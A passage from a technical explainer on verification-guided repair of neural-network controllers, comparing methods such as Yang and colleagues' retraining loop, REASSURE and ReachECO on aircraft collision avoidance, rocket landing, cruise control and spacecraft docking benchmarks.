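The same formula would work poorly on the rocket. Suppose the rocket leans to the right and the raw outputs are (y₂, y₃) = (0.3, 1.2), which violates property 1. The nearest edge is y₂ = 0, so with α = 0.01 the target is (−0.003, 1.2). The engine angle changes from 4.4° to about −0.045°, and the side thrust stays at 83 per cent in the wrong direction. The new outputs satisfy property 1 but do not straighten the rocket. Retraining in the simulator instead uses the reward to determine which control should change and by how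 much.

A network can also lose accuracy while it learns the new targets. Yang and colleagues therefore offer a second version, which they call minimal repair. It minimises a weighted sum

w · L_u + (1 − w) · L_c

where L_u is the total distance of the unsafe outputs from safety and L_c is the network's error on its training data. They tested both versions on the 35 ACAS Xu networks that they found to be unsafe. The original training data are not public, so they drew 10,000 training points and 5,000 test points from the input space.

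Yang and colleagues compared their method with ART, an earlier method that trains against an over-approximation of the network's outputs. A loose over-approximation can include unsafe outputs that the network never produces, and training to remove them may reduce accuracy without making the network safer. They report that their experiments confirmed this loss of accuracy, and that their own repairs had a negligible effect on performance.

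They use all the vertices of the unsafe outputs instead of searching for the worst one, and state that the worst one is always among them. This is true if a single constraint defines the forbidden set, but can fail if several do. For example, the segment of outputs from (y₂, y₃) = (−1, 3) to (3, −1) crosses property 1's forbidden quadrant between (0, 2) and (2, 0). Both of those points lie on the edge of the quadrant, so their distance from safety is zero, but the midpoint (1, 1) is one unit inside. If this were the only unsafe piece, L_u would be zero and training would not correct it. A real network usually has many unsafe pieces, and the reported repairs succeeded anyway, but adding a few interior points would be a sensible precaution.

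In the 2021 preprint, Yang and colleagues applied the supervised approach to the 11 HorizontalCAS networks that violated a property. All 11 then passed the check, again with a negligible loss of performance, according to the preprint.

### Fifteen repairs of the rocket controllers

The preprint also contains the rocket experiment, in which Yang and colleagues repaired each of three unsafe controllers five times. All 15 repairs produced a controller that provably satisfies both properties, after two to six rounds. The repairs took between 302 and 2,633 seconds (5 to 44 minutes) according to the results table, although the text gives a different minimum.

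The average reward changed by between −16.5 and +8.8 per cent, and it rose in 11 of the 15 cases. Some of the gains may come from the extra training that every repair includes. Separating this effect from that of the penalty would require training the same controllers for as many extra episodes without the penalty.

A loss of 16.5 per cent would be a lot to give up for such a weak rule. However, the outcome varied between repairs of the same controller, and every repaired controller has been proved to obey the same rule. An engineer can therefore run several repairs and keep the controller with the highest reward, without weakening the guarantee.

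Retraining the controller to satisfy one property sometimes made it violate the other. The properties cover opposite leans, so no state falls under both, but the same weights determine the output in every state. Suppose retraining lowers the bias of y₂ by 0.1, which helps with property 1 because it makes y₂ negative in more states. In a state with a leftward lean, this could change the outputs from (0.05, −0.2), which property 2 allows because y₂ is positive, to (−0.05, −0.2), which it forbids. The loop therefore has to check both properties in every round, even if the original controller satisfied one of them.

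Yang and colleagues have made their software for the method available. According to its code page, *Veritex*, the software accepts networks in the common ONNX and PyTorch formats, computes the entire unsafe input region, and can produce a repaired network in either format.

Fifteen successes in fifteen attempts are encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the attempts were independent, a method that fails 18 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in all fifteen. The attempts also involve only three controllers, all with the same architecture.

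### Whether the loop ever ends

A new round can uncover new violations, so the loop might go on forever. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, study this question for methods that repeatedly find bad inputs (counterexamples) and remove them. They write repair as an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to f(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in I

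Here θ is the network's weights, J measures lost performance, and f is zero or above exactly when the output is safe. The problem has infinitely many constraints, one for each input in the region I. In each round, the repair program solves an easier problem with constraints only for the counterexamples found so far, and a verifier then looks for another.

Whether this process ends can depend on which counterexample the verifier returns. For example, the toy network y = 2 · ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) + b starts with b = −0.5, and the program may change only b, by as little as possible, to make y at least 0.01. The worst input is x = 0. If the verifier returns that input, the program raises b to 0.01 and the repair is complete.

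Suppose the verifier returns x = 0.1 instead. The program raises b to −0.19, just enough to fix that input. The verifier then returns x = 0.05 and b rises to −0.09, then x = 0.025 and b rises to −0.04. If the verifier keeps halving x, b gets closer to 0.01 without reaching it. The network therefore never becomes safe, even though each correction fixes a genuine counterexample.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the repair process ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons. They also prove that it can run forever on ReLU networks if the input region is unbounded or if the verifier may return any counterexample. They leave the question open for ReLU networks with a bounded input region and a verifier that always returns the worst counterexample. The rocket's input region is bounded, but a proof that the process ends in that case would not show that Yang and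 colleagues' loop ends, because their loop penalizes violations without guaranteeing that it removes the ones it has found.

In practice, the choice of counterexample seems to matter less. Boetius and colleagues compared verifiers that stop at the first counterexample with verifiers that search for the worst one, on ACAS Xu networks and on a network that classifies handwritten digits. Searching for the worst case often reduced the number of rounds, but each round took longer, and repair was consistently faster when the verifier stopped early. Programs that can find counterexamples but can't prove there are none could save still more time. This suggests that, at least for the supervised repairs, it may be unnecessary to compute the whole unsafe region in every round. The early rounds could use a quick search, with the exact analysis saved for the final proof.

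Yang and colleagues set a maximum number of rounds in their supervised algorithm. If the loop reaches it without succeeding, the engineer knows that the network is still unsafe. The computing time is wasted and there is no usable controller, but the loop has not produced a false guarantee.

### Mistakes that happen many steps earlier

A repair can also do what it was designed to do without making the vehicle safe. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) object that one-step repairs, among which they include Yang and colleagues' method, can come too late, because a state can be harmless in itself yet leave no action that prevents a later accident. They call the states from which an accident is unavoidable the losing set.

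In Tran and colleagues' braking study, for example, a car under full braking needs about v²/25 metres to stop, or 16 metres at 20 metres per second. If the car is 10 metres from the obstacle at that speed, every available command leads to a collision, so a rule about that decision cannot help. The car had to start braking at least 6 metres earlier, about five decisions before, when a check that looks only one step ahead would have found nothing wrong.

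The objection applies more to the guarantee than to the training. Yang and colleagues retrain over whole episodes, so the critic's estimates include what happens many steps after an action. The retrained controller may well have learned to correct a lean earlier. But the proof covers only the sign of the steering commands in a single decision, so it would also hold for a controller that corrects every lean too late.

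For the rocket, the proof alone is easy to obtain through shielding, a technique that overrides a controller's action whenever it would be unsafe. A shield for property 1 needs only one rule, which sets y₂ to −0.001 if the state lies in the property's input region and neither y₂ nor y₃ is negative. Every network then satisfies the property without retraining, but such a small engine angle does almost nothing to straighten the rocket. The retrained controllers are more useful because they also kept most of their reward in simulated flights.

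### Repairs with a guarantee

Several methods avoid open-ended retraining by calculating the change to the network. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method changes the weights of one layer while keeping the original pattern of active and inactive neurons. The output then depends linearly on the change, so a linear program can find the smallest change that repairs the network. Boetius and colleagues note that this method is guaranteed to finish and to find an optimal repair, but only works for two-dimensional input spaces.

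REASSURE, which Fu and Li present in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, keeps the controller's existing weights. It finds the linear region that contains a faulty input and builds a small additional network, a patch, for that region. Adding the patch to the original network provably corrects the fault and changes the output only locally. This addresses the problem of one repair breaking another property, since a patch for a rightward lean need not affect the controller's output for a leftward one. But a controller whose faults are spread over thousands of linear regions may need a very large patch.

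*REGLO* (Fu et al., 2022) repairs a different fault, in which the output changes too much when the input changes slightly. Any violation of a limit on this change must involve a steep gradient, so the method uses gradients to find the regions that contain violations. It then computes the smallest change in the weights that provably removes them.

These methods guarantee what the network will output for given inputs, which answers the first objection. They don't answer the second, because someone still has to know which outputs will keep the vehicle safe several steps later.

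### Training with the verifier in the loop

Another approach includes the closed-loop proof in training, so that the controller learns to be both safe and easy to verify. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) first replace the physics with a ReLU network, so that a neural-network verifier can analyze the controller and physics together. They then take a pre-trained controller and train it to be safe for one step, then two, and so on up to a target of K steps.

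The training program needs a number that measures how far a proof is from succeeding. Suppose the vehicle must avoid positions between a and b, and the verifier has shown that its position after k steps lies between l and u. The cost is

max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

which is zero exactly when the two intervals do not overlap, apart from a shared endpoint. For an obstacle between 4 and 5 and a computed range of 3 to 4.2, the cost is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If training lowers the top of the range to 3.9, the cost falls to zero and the proof for that step succeeds. The bounds come from the α,β-CROWN family of methods, which can also calculate how they change with the controller's weights. The program can therefore reduce this cost by gradient descent, along with the ordinary training loss.

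Two further measures make longer proofs possible. Retraining a controller to be safe at step 20 can make it unsafe at step 12, so the program stores sets of starting states that came close to danger at earlier steps and continues to train on them. If no single controller works for all starting states, the program keeps one that works for some and trains another for the rest. The vehicle then uses the controller that works for its starting state.

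Wu and colleagues tested the method on lane following, vehicle obstacle avoidance and three drone tasks, one with moving obstacles. They report proofs over horizons up to ten times as long as those of the best earlier methods, with little loss of reward. Training is still not guaranteed to succeed. The proof also applies only to the neural network that approximates the physics, so someone has to show separately that the network matches the real motion. In one of their examples, a drone must fly safely for 50 steps, whereas a ten-second rocket descent takes about 600.

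### Working back from a failed closed-loop proof

Kresse and colleagues try to answer both objections with ReachECO, which repairs a controller by looking for the earlier decision that led to trouble. It works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many box-shaped cells and take one fixed action in each. The method proceeds as follows:

1. Push boxes of possible states through the controller and the physics, one decision at a time, until some box may enter the danger zone at the next step.
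2. Try other actions for that box. If one of them avoids the danger, note it as a possible repair.
3. If none does, go back to the box one step earlier and look for an action that keeps the vehicle safe for two steps. Continue backwards in this way, adding one step to the required safe period each time. An action counts only if every box it can lead to also has a safe action.
4. Once every failure has at least one possible repair, use a constraint solver to choose a single action for each cell so that all the failures disappear together. Among the solutions, prefer those close to the original controller. If the requirements conflict, go further back for some of them.
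5. Apply the changes and resume the forward analysis from the earliest step they affect.

When the search shows that no action can save a vehicle in some region, the program adds that region to its record of the losing set. Later searches can treat the region as dangerous without exploring it again.

Kresse and colleagues use controllers built as digital circuits from small lookup tables. Gradient descent can still train these circuits. The repaired controller is

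π′(x) = π₀(x) + Σ g_q(x)Δ_q

where the sum runs over the repaired cells, g_q(x) is 1 if x lies in cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction for that cell. The controller's behaviour outside these cells stays exactly the same. A ReLU network cannot copy this precisely, because its output is continuous and so a correction has to fade in near the edge of a region.

A controller that ReachECO returns is provably safe over the chosen number of steps, or for all time if the sets of states stop growing. Kresse and colleagues also prove that ReachECO always ends, provided that the cells, candidate actions and number of steps are finite and the constraint solver finds a solution whenever one exists. It may end with "unknown". If ReachECO tries every action, it finds a repair whenever one can be proved safe with its approximate model of the motion. Kresse and colleagues call this exhaustive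 search largely aspirational, and in their experiments ReachECO tries only a few actions, so "unknown" could mean that it has missed a repair.

The first test was adaptive cruise control, in which a car must not hit the slower vehicle ahead. The task has two state variables, relative distance and relative speed, and its losing set is known exactly. Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers and compared ReachECO with other methods. In the table, retraining means supervised training on the failures that a verifier found. BBReach verifies cell-based controllers, and NCubeV verifies ReLU networks.

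| Method | Given the losing set | Safety proved | Mean time | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| BBReach with retraining | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| NCubeV with retraining | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| NCubeV with REASSURE | yes | no | 88 s | 1.2% |
| ReachECO, full braking only | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| STLGym | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% |

The figures support the complaint that retraining changes far more of a controller's behavior than the faulty part. BBReach with retraining altered almost every action to fix a problem that ReachECO fixed by altering one action in twelve. The mean reward of the ReachECO controllers also rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

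STLGym retrains a controller with a reward based on signal temporal logic, a language for requirements over time. Manganaris and colleagues explain that this logic can measure how strongly a run satisfies or violates a requirement. After 200,000 further training steps, none of the STLGym controllers was safe in every simulated run, and some had lost much of their reward.

The comparison is less fair for the patches. REASSURE changed the fewest actions, but the ReLU network it repaired was safer to begin with. Its patch added 2,350 parameters, more than the 1,943 in the whole rocket controller. NCubeV could not check the patched network because it does not support that architecture, so the lack of a proof does not mean the repair failed.

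Cruise control is also an easy case, because braking is always the right remedy. When Kresse and colleagues gave ReachECO a smaller set of starting states and 11 possible actions, it took 163 seconds on average without any record of the losing set, 29 seconds when it built up the record as it went, and 3 seconds with the exact losing set. On the full set of starting states, searching 11 actions was not feasible without the exact losing set, and ReachECO succeeded only when full braking was the one action it considered.

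The second test was the spacecraft docking problem, on which Mandal and colleagues' earlier reachability attempts had failed. ReachECO produced proofs for three controllers, covering the whole flight until the craft docks, in 15 to 65 minutes each. The reachable sets took more than 850 steps to reach the target. One controller needed no changes and another needed changes in five cells. The third was unsafe in about a quarter of simulated flights, and the program changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001 per cent of the total. The method succeeded partly because the controllers have a fixed action in each cell, so the analysis did not have to bound a network's output. The search was also easier because the candidate actions came from a simple backup controller that steers towards the docking point at a safe speed.

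In the third test, a car had to drive round two obstacles. The original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 cells and obtained a proof in 42 seconds. Simulated runs almost never enter some of these cells, and Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that the failures there may be rare but real, or may exist only in the approximate sets. If they exist only in the sets, ReachECO changed a controller that was already safe to make it provable. Changing 39 cells for this reason does little harm, but looser sets would lead to more unnecessary changes.

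ReachECO cannot repair Yang and colleagues' rocket controllers as they stand, because they are ReLU networks with continuous outputs. Someone would first have to train a cell-based controller for the landing and write equations for the physics. That controller might also need too many cells. The docking controller has more than 330 million cells for four state variables, or about 135 divisions per variable if they are spread evenly, and nine inputs divided as finely would give about 10¹⁹. The program stores corrections only for the cells it changes and analyses only those the vehicle can reach, so the total may not prevent a repair. But Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few dimensions, and they name higher-dimensional systems as the most important remaining challenge.
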